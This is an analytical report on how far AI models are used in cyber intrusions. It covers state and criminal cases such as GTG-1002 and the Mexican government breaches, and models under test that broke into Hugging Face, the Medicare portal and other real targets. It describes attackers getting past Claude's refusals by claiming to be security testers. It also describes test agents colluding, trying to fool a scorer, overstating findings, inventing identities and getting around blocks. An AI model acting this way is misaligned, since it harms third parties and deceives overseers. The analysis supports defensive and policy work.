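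On a victim's network, investigators mostly see what someone did and must infer how they decided to do it. Hundreds of varied commands within a minute suggest automation, but attackers were writing fast scripts long before language models existed. Good English in a phishing email is now almost useless as evidence about its author, though it used to help a little. Intruders sometimes leave a file that calls a named model or contains instructions written for one, but careful intruders delete such files.

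Seized computers can show whether attackers used a model, since they may hold the model itself and a record of its work. But police usually obtain them months after an intrusion, and mostly from people who were careless or lived where police could arrest them. Intelligence services can learn about groups that the police can't arrest, for example by reading their messages. Hackers exaggerate to one another, though, so a message saying that "the AI did it all" needs checking against evidence from the attacked network.

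A gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines leaves no provider logs, so investigators must rely on the other sources. Some attackers will rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which might keep logs, but careful attackers can avoid using one.

### Forty intrusions and ten reports

Suppose 100 intrusions happen in a year and the attackers use AI in 40 of them. Investigators examine all 100 and recognise AI in a quarter of the cases where it was present:

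40 × 0.25 = 10

The annual report lists ten AI-assisted intrusions. A reader who takes that as the total will think 10% of attackers used AI, when the true share was 40%. The reader can't correct the figure without knowing how often investigators recognise AI use, because they could also have reported ten cases if there were only ten and they recognised them all, or if there were 100 and they recognised a tenth.

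The ten published cases can also give a wrong idea of which models attackers prefer. Suppose 20 of the 40 attackers used a provider's service and the other 20 ran open-weight models privately. If investigators recognise nine cases in the first group and one in the second, nine of the ten published cases will involve a provider's model, even though attackers used the two kinds equally.

Trends in reported cases are no more reliable than the counts themselves. If AI use rises from 40 intrusions to 60 the next year while the share recognized rises from a quarter to a half, reports triple from 10 to 30, although use has grown by only half. If attackers instead move to open-weight models and the share recognized falls to a sixth, the 60 uses again produce 10 reports, and AI use appears not to have grown.

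Mistakes can also raise the count. If investigators wrongly identify AI use in 5% of the 60 intrusions that didn't involve it, they add three false cases to the ten real ones. They will be more tempted to attribute fast attacks and tidy code to AI as it becomes the expected explanation.

### Rare, or seldom seen?

The small number of public cases could mean that attackers seldom use capable models, or that investigators seldom recognise their use. Lambert, an AI researcher who has defended open-weight models, leaned towards the first view in early autumn. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have coped if Mythos had leaked in April.

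At the end of October, he largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October" online, was straining incident response teams. The wave doesn't settle the question, because a disclosure means that somebody reported a flaw, and defenders have the same models. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so disclosures would have risen sharply that year even if no criminal had used a model.

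How much a lack of cases proves depends on how likely investigators were to notice them. If attackers used AI in 40 intrusions and investigators had a 25% chance of recognising each one, the probability of finding none would be 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. Finding none would then be very good evidence that attackers used AI in fewer than 40 intrusions. If the attackers ran open-weight models privately and investigators had only a 1% chance of recognising each intrusion, the probability would be 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so finding none would be almost no evidence that such use was rarer.

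Both readings are probably right, but about different kinds of use. AI help with writing, translation and code is cheap, hard to recognise and useful to almost any criminal, so it is likely to be much more common than the reported cases suggest. Using an AI agent to run most of a complex intrusion takes more skill, offers less benefit to attackers whose existing methods still work, and tends to create more activity that defenders can notice. This use is likely to be much rarer, although public counts can't show how rare.

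Large effects from AI should be easier to detect than its use, because nobody has to identify the model. If AI were making attackers much more successful, serious intrusions and losses should rise faster than before, and attackers should exploit new flaws sooner after disclosure. CSIS wants CISA to lead the design of a national system for tracking breaches, which could supply data on these changes if it covered enough victims. A rise could still have other causes, such as a new criminal market or better reporting, so analysts would need some cases in which they knew what the model had contributed.

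Even good figures would take time to show the effect of the models released in 2026. Victims learn of ransomware within days, but the Chinese state hackers in the Canadian assessment were active in government networks over four years. If a spy started using GLM-5.3 in September, the intrusions might not appear in any statistics until 2030.

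## Documented use by states and criminals

The best-known case of attackers using an AI agent is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The company named the attackers GTG-1002 and believes they work for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models write programs and run commands, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

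Journalists both overstated and understated what Anthropic claimed about the attack. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* states that the attack "was prevented".

### How GTG-1002 used Claude

The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. One agent might check whether a password worked while another sorted files, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

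By Anthropic's account, Claude mapped the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords to reach other machines, and which data to take. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. At ten minutes each, one person could review the work on all 30 targets in five hours.

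Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace, number and pattern of requests, but the percentage depends heavily on the unit. The operator's share in the example is between 1% and 14% when measured in hours, but it would be close to zero when measured in commands, since Claude at its busiest carried out several operations a second. The share would be much larger if the count included building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that it was the hardest part of the whole system.

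Claude also made mistakes that a careful human hacker probably wouldn't. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. An agent won't retry a failed step that it has recorded as a success, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

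### The dispute over the evidence

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account within days. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", heise online reports. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable.

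Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may well have helped defenders, but the public still can't check the claim. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), which covers March and April 2026, still describes the case as disputed and notes that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected it. *FragBench* (2026), an academic paper that grades reported cases by their evidence, gives GTG-1002 its top grade, "directly observed". That grade is fair if it means someone watched the model being used, but the only known observer was Anthropic, which sells the model.

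Beaumont was right that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic's report had already described them as standard open-source programs for testing security. Anthropic claimed that a model, not a team of people, had operated them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made a more damaging criticism. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but CyberScoop quotes her as writing that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the output was.

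Other sceptics argued that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. They were probably right about the models of September 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than anything GTG-1002 could have used, never finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack. But a model of that kind could do most of the work between human reviews, which is roughly what Anthropic described. The sceptics' general claim was out of date by April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps.

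The attackers' motives were also in some doubt. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where somebody was likely to notice them, when they could have built their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the open-weight models of 2025, and the group may have thought that using it was worth the risk of detection.

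Anthropic's attribution to China is difficult to assess. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours suggest a salaried team in a particular time zone, but that team could work for a private contractor. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

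### Nine Mexican government bodies

The evidence for the next big case came from outside the AI companies. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, were testing new ways to monitor hackers online when they found publicly accessible material from an attack, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the conversations were about break-ins at Mexican government bodies.

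Gambit published a blog post on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The attack ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and compromised nine bodies, with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the main AI tools. The researchers found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. It isn't clear whether the attack was carried out by a small group, as Live Science describes, or a single operator, as Check Point Research describes.

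Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. According to SC Media, Claude also objected to requests to delete logs, and the attacker overcame this by posing as an authorised security researcher. GTG-1002 had made much the same claim a few months earlier.

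According to Gambit, the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, asking for help with moving through networks, choosing credentials and estimating the risk of detection. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused to comply with the hacker's attempts to break its rules, Claims Journal reports. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT refused the openly criminal questions and answered others that looked like ordinary network administration.

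People did much of the work themselves. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI-assisted automation. But Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the AI produced thousands of reports specifying which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. If so, the attacker may have followed the model's plan about as often as they directed the model.

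In January, the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility and then tried to reach the separate network that controls its equipment. That attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, examined the recovered material for this part of the attack. Its *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the "primary technical executor".

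Gambit had a commercial motive to dramatize the story, since it announced $61 million in funding at the same time. Its evidence is still better than the public evidence for GTG-1002. A second company has examined part of the recovered material, and Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic's response is fairly strong evidence because the company probably did not want to confirm that someone had used its product to steal from a government.

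The size of the theft is less certain. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Gambit's count of 195 million identities and tax records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so if the count is right, it must include companies, dead people or duplicates. The conversations show what the attacker asked for and what Claude reported back. Some successes reported in the Chinese campaign were invented, so the ones reported here cannot all be assumed real without checking the victims' own systems.

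### Russian espionage in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic doesn't specify which model each group used. This matters because Haiku is a small, cheap model, while Opus was among the best models on general sale for much of that period.

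The most serious espionage case is GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drones.

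Anthropic describes many successful break-ins but gives no total. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used their systems to deliver malware to guests. A government technology authority in North Africa lost more than 300,000 national identity records.

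The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets and setting up phishing to running commands inside networks and organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person chose each target, but some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule without anyone present.

The group's AI agents also checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. An attacker can test malware against security software in private as often as he likes, which he can't do against a live security team. So a model can help with this part of evasion, even though Irregular's tests had found little improvement in evasion overall. Anthropic writes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders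 can produce them.

In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on the theft and malware delivery through hotel Wi-Fi, which it calls CaptiveCrunch. This makes it much more likely that the intrusions happened as described, but the public evidence that Claude ran them is still mainly Anthropic's account of its own logs.

### Data thieves, students and a hacktivist

Criminals in the same report used agents mostly to go faster and reach more victims. Anthropic tracks several of them as GTG-50014 and suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a company that provides online software and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took login tokens, which give access to an account without a password. It took tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.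 AI agents did nearly all of the work.

In another of these intrusions, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They tended to give the agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how the victim's systems were arranged. Anthropic notes that the operators often may not have understood those systems themselves. The operators still decided how to make money from the results.

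Some of the damage is unverified. The attackers claimed that they could remotely control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic presents this only as their claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

The group GTG-10007 came closer to being able to find unknown flaws, the ability that worries governments most. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. Anthropic calls their work espionage and says some of what they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't claim that the Chinese state directed them. They targeted about 50 organisations. They extracted student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

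The students and their colleagues also built a workflow in which Claude examined the software of security products and network devices, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. The workflow produced working exploits for several families of devices. For one line of research, Anthropic counts more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, but only the group's own members confirmed its discoveries, so the count is uncertain. Anthropic then saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of device at government organisations, but describes these only as attempts.

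GTG-10007 never used Mythos, but it seems to have automated much of the exploit-writing by running weaker models around the clock in a loop with good tools. This is what one would expect from Australia's warning about harnesses.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 organisations as targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the hacktivist wrote an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and it worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, for all of the AI use.

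GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from one AI vendor and then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The case is one of the few public signs of how much a criminal might want access to frontier models, and it is also some evidence that good access controls work.

### Cases with less public evidence

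Amazon's threat analysts identified a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*. These devices control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. One organisation can own several, so the count can't be compared directly with the number of victims in other cases.

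Google's threat intelligence group has reported the first documented zero-day exploit developed by AI, according to *Synthetic APTs* (2026). The group also observed attackers moving from using AI for ordinary productivity to deploying malware that calls on AI during an attack. The exploit is good evidence that attackers gained a difficult skill from AI, but weaker evidence of whether a model can carry out the rest of an intrusion, because it covers only one stage.

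The strongest claim of autonomy concerns JadePuffer, a July 2026 case that *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) calls the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. The paper also mentions an open-source harness used to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. But somebody had to set up the model, start it and, in a ransomware case, collect any money. Depending on what "entirely" covers, JadePuffer may be compatible with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's judgement, four months later, that attacks were not yet fully autonomous.

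Some catalogued cases rest on much less evidence. *FragBench* lists a phishing kit called COINBAIT, and analysts inferred AI use from the style of its files. That style is a reasonable lead for an investigator, but it can't establish much about which model wrote the files or what else the model did.

### Ordinary misuse

These cases are unusual, and Anthropic chose those in its September report because they were the most notable and novel. Anthropic also did a broader analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Writing a tool falls well short of running an intrusion, and some of those tools may never have reached a victim.

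Anthropic concluded that high-risk accounts now stood out by orchestration, meaning how well their users connected models, tools and tasks into a working system, and no longer by technical skill. This fits GTG-1002, where building the framework was harder than supervising the attacks. But the 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic caught.

### What agencies say about named states

The UK's NCSC was already writing about state use before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. In its 2025 annual review, it stated that actors linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models, as quoted in The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. It listed these uses:

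- evading detection
- supporting reconnaissance
- processing stolen data
- getting into systems through social engineering
- supporting vulnerability research and exploit development

The listed uses cover most of an intrusion, but the sentence doesn't link any of them to a particular country, so it's unclear whether North Korea's hackers, for example, used AI to develop exploits or only to write better messages. The NCSC was also describing language models in general, so its statement isn't evidence that any of the four countries used a frontier model. The statement may well be based on intelligence reporting, and Anthropic's later cases make the claims about China and Russia more credible.

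In November 2026 the NCSC said it had observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open-source models instead of developing their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. ITPro adds that they did this to suit their intelligence requirements, which could mean anything from writing exploits to translating and sorting stolen Ukrainian documents. These two uses would have very different consequences for defenders.

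Anthropic's evidence and the NCSC's seem to conflict on Russia, since GTG-20006 used a closed American model. Russian groups most likely use both closed American models and others. Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, so anyone who relied on its reports alone would have thought Russian spies preferred Claude.

In November, the NCSC assessed that China has the intent and the best capability to use AI in cyber operations against critical infrastructure and other strategic targets, according to Новини.LIVE's *Британская разведка назвала Россию и Китай главными киберугрозами*. This is a judgement about intent and capability, not a report that China has done so. According to the same article, the agency thinks the people who direct cyber operations remain an important part of them.

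O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations since September 2026. The NCSC's statement does not name any state. Attackers take agent frameworks designed for security testing and run them with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks knocked services offline or breached systems. None used a new vulnerability, and the NCSC attributed the change to how quickly and persistently attackers could work at low cost.

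This observation comes from victims' reports to a government agency, so it doesn't depend on an AI company's logs. It also suggests that frontier models weren't responsible, at least where the attackers used cheap open ones. The rise began in the month when CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, but O Liberal doesn't link the rise to any particular model. It also gives no figures, so "significant" could mean a rise of 25% or a tenfold one.

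### Whether AI changed the outcome

Klein estimated that GTG-1002's work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. A Chinese intelligence service could have hired that many people and carried out the campaign anyway, so AI mainly saves it labour, which it could use to attack more targets. The lone hacktivist with 14 victims might not have been able to carry out a campaign at all without the same saving. AI may therefore make the most difference to attackers who are less capable to begin with, even though spies get most of the attention.

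Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument in its September report, writing that state and non-state attackers now have access to the same advanced capabilities. Its own cases don't quite support that claim. The hacktivist and the data thieves did things that used to need a team, but nobody has shown that they stayed hidden in a well-defended government network for years, as the Chinese hackers in Canada did. Money, patience and secret sources of information still matter, and attackers don't get them by using a model through a stolen API key.

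The criminal cases lack a proper comparison with attacks made without AI. The attackers took three hours to get from a stolen token to control of a victim's cloud systems, but Anthropic gives no times for the same people before they had AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The best evidence would be a record of one group attacking similar companies with and without a model, but investigators may never get one.

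Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. It also found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which agrees with what the NCSC saw in Britain. The overview in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* likewise found that attackers mostly use language models to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks.

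In the table, an effect counts as shown only if there is a comparison with what the attackers could have done without the model.

| Case | Frontier at the time? | What people still did | Effect shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Probably, but Anthropic published no version | Built the framework, chose targets, approved major steps | No, only an estimate that it replaced about ten people |
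| Mexican breaches, 2025–26 | Claude possibly, GPT-4.1 no | Worked alongside the models throughout | No, though Gambit reports much faster intrusions |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Unclear, but not Fable or Mythos | Chose each target, adjusted the workflows | No |
| GTG-50014, data thieves | Unclear, but not Fable or Mythos | Set general goals, handled extortion | No, speeds have no earlier baseline |
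| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Unclear, but not Fable or Mythos | Took part in intrusions, used the exploits | No, though the exploit research is suggestive |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Unclear, but not Fable or Mythos | One person set the aims and ran the agents | Not measured, but hard to explain without AI |
| FortiGate devices | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Unknown | Reportedly nothing during the operation | No |
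| Attacks on UK organisations since September 2026 | Not where attackers used cheap open models, otherwise unknown | Unknown | The NCSC reports faster, more persistent attacks, without figures |

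## Intrusions by models under test

The spies, extortionists and hacktivists who used Claude were all trying to get into networks. In 2026, models also got into real organisations' systems while developers were training or testing them. No person had chosen those organisations as targets. The largest known case was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

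On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers over a weekend. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but at the time it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test.

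OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a hard test of exploit writing, with tens of thousands of agents. It later let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records at its offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

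The agents started with Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. Within about two days of finding the credentials, they had administrator-level or similar access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The main model was an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

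The agents were apparently trying to pass their test. Investigators inferred this from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which is good but imperfect evidence of what drove their behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks often started looking for ways to cheat. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

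OpenAI says a primary cause of the attack was agents trying to look up solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the events better, because the agents had found a way to generate the answers within hours and so had little need to steal them. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and sought data from Hugging Face that would help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

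OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry and could redact non-public information, though METR says its report marks any important redactions. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not assess the extent of the security compromise, so the public account of what the agents under test reached comes from the two companies involved.

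### Claude, a British test and an Australian portal

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during six of those runs. Anthropic had given the models capture-the-flag challenges against fictional targets and incorrectly told them they had no internet access.

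The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from a security company to go further into that company's infrastructure. It had considered whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not.
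- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Britain's AISI had a similar problem in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so these were attempts rather than confirmed break-ins.

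OpenAI reviewed its earlier records and found another case, from June. An agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The data it saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

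In the other three cases, testers had asked the models to hack something, even if it wasn't the organisation they ended up attacking. The Medicare agent had been given only a research question. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was blocked from getting certain information from the portal and found a way around the block.

### What real targets add to the test results

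AISI's ranges don't measure how well a model would do against a network that wasn't built for it to attack. These incidents provide some evidence about how well it would do.

| Incident | How difficult was it? | Did the target notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Required previously unknown flaws, as well as exposed credentials | Yes |
| Anthropic's three cases | Basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords | No, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached |
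| AISI's test | Attempts failed | Yes, a maintainer rejected the malicious code |
| Medicare portal | "not super-sophisticated", according to OpenAI | No |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence of capability. Nobody had set up a path through the company's systems for the agents to find, yet they found new flaws, turned them into working exploits and moved between servers, which are the steps that make an intrusion complex. The company also had a security team, which cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. The case therefore shows that agents could outpace real defenders for a while, but not that they could stay hidden from them.

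An outside attacker might struggle to match the computing power behind the attack. METR thinks the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even in a very long run. AISI put a long run with an Opus model at about $85, and 700 runs at that price would cost about $60,000. The real cost may have been far higher, since OpenAI used an unreleased model and withheld some figures on transcript length. A state or a successful ransomware gang could still afford several times $60,000.

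Relaxed safeguards also matter, but differently for an attacker than for a developer. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The experiment measured how often models strayed from a task, so it doesn't establish how often the same protections would stop a criminal who asks for an attack and keeps rephrasing the request. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did.

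The agents lacked the human guidance that an attacker would provide, and many spent days on schemes to fool a scorer. Someone who wanted Hugging Face's data could have directed them to it from the start. OpenAI warned that others might deliberately use comparable abilities as these become more widely available.

The Anthropic and Medicare cases are weaker evidence about frontier models because the targets were easy to break into. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Claude broke into one of its victims after a scan of about 9,000 targets. A much less capable model might have done the same. The cases do suggest that an agent that tries enough targets will find some it can break into. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 measures how often Claude strayed onto a real target and got in. It doesn't measure how often Claude succeeded when it tried, so it can't be used to estimate an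 attacker's success rate.

The most worrying part may be that only one of the four victims (Hugging Face, the two organisations Anthropic had reached and Services Australia) detected the intrusion itself. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the June breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Four victims are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they make a lack of reported AI intrusions less reassuring.

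None of this is evidence that attackers have such models or want to use them this way. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never offered for sale. The agents also did not have to do what a thief or spy must do after getting in, such as collect a ransom or keep access for a year.

### How officials described the events

The NCSC responded with a statement on 4 August, according to the UK Defence Journal, which notes that the agency discussed no individual cases. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called what the frontier models had done "unsanctioned actions" and said that some incidents had involved "human-like deceptive behaviour". The second phrase probably refers to AISI's test, in which an agent invented people.

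Whitehouse called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. Most of this advice is for whoever builds or runs a model. Only the last part of the NCSC statement, on following established security fundamentals, applies equally to a company like Pellow Freight. The statement does not mention an attacker, an adversary or an intrusion.

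NCSC-UK writes differently about hostile use of AI than about test accidents. In May 2025, it forecast that AI-enabled tools would expand access to "intrusion capability" among "state and non-state actors". Its November 2026 annual review also presents the threat as the use of AI by states and criminals, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. In a notice about agent frameworks that month, the agency blamed malicious actors. It therefore seems to treat test accidents as an AI safety problem and hostile use as a cyber threat, though it hasn't published a rule for telling them apart.

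Australian officials used language closer to how one would describe a break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "unauthorised access" to the Medicare portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. Services Australia had rated the impact as low. The government also set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing laws are suitable for AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

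### Whether an intrusion needs an attacker

Agencies warn about the use of frontier AI in intrusion operations, but it isn't clear whether this includes events like the one at Hugging Face. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, files these events under "accidental cyberattacks", which implies that they were attacks but that nobody meant to carry them out.

The best argument for including these intrusions in official figures is that the victim has to respond as it would to any other. For five days after its disclosure, Hugging Face had no public explanation of who had broken in. It had to remove the intruder, find out what had been taken and call the police, just as it would have after a break-in by a criminal gang. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed there was "no malicious intent", but the break-in had still happened. If official figures leave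 such cases out, they will understate how often AI agents get into networks. Excluding cases based on intent would also give real attackers an excuse, since a state caught inside a rival's network could claim that an experiment had gone wrong.

The word "operation" doesn't exclude the Hugging Face attack either. The agents divided up the work, followed coordinators and pursued an aim, even if a silly one. In some of their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

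The main argument against counting these intrusions as "use" of AI is that most readers will take the word to mean use by a spy or a criminal. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving agents that acted against their users' intentions. Not all of these were break-ins, but adding even half of them to the few public cases of hostile use would suggest that attackers had adopted frontier models much faster than anyone has shown. Counting them would also let an agency cite accidents in American laboratories as confirmation of its forecast about Russia and China.

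Deliberate and accidental intrusions also need different remedies. Governments can indict hackers or impose sanctions on the people who direct them. To prevent more accidental intrusions by models under test, they need developers to supervise the tests better and tell victims sooner. A single total for both kinds of intrusion would be a poor guide to either policy.

The second argument is stronger for a phrase used in threat warnings. Agencies should count these events as intrusions and record that no attacker was involved, but they shouldn't cite them as evidence of use by attackers. However, a case isn't necessarily accidental just because nobody named a target. Some of the data thieves in Anthropic's September report gave their agents only a general goal and let them work out the rest. If such an agent broke into a company its owner had never heard of, the owner would still have set out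 to steal.

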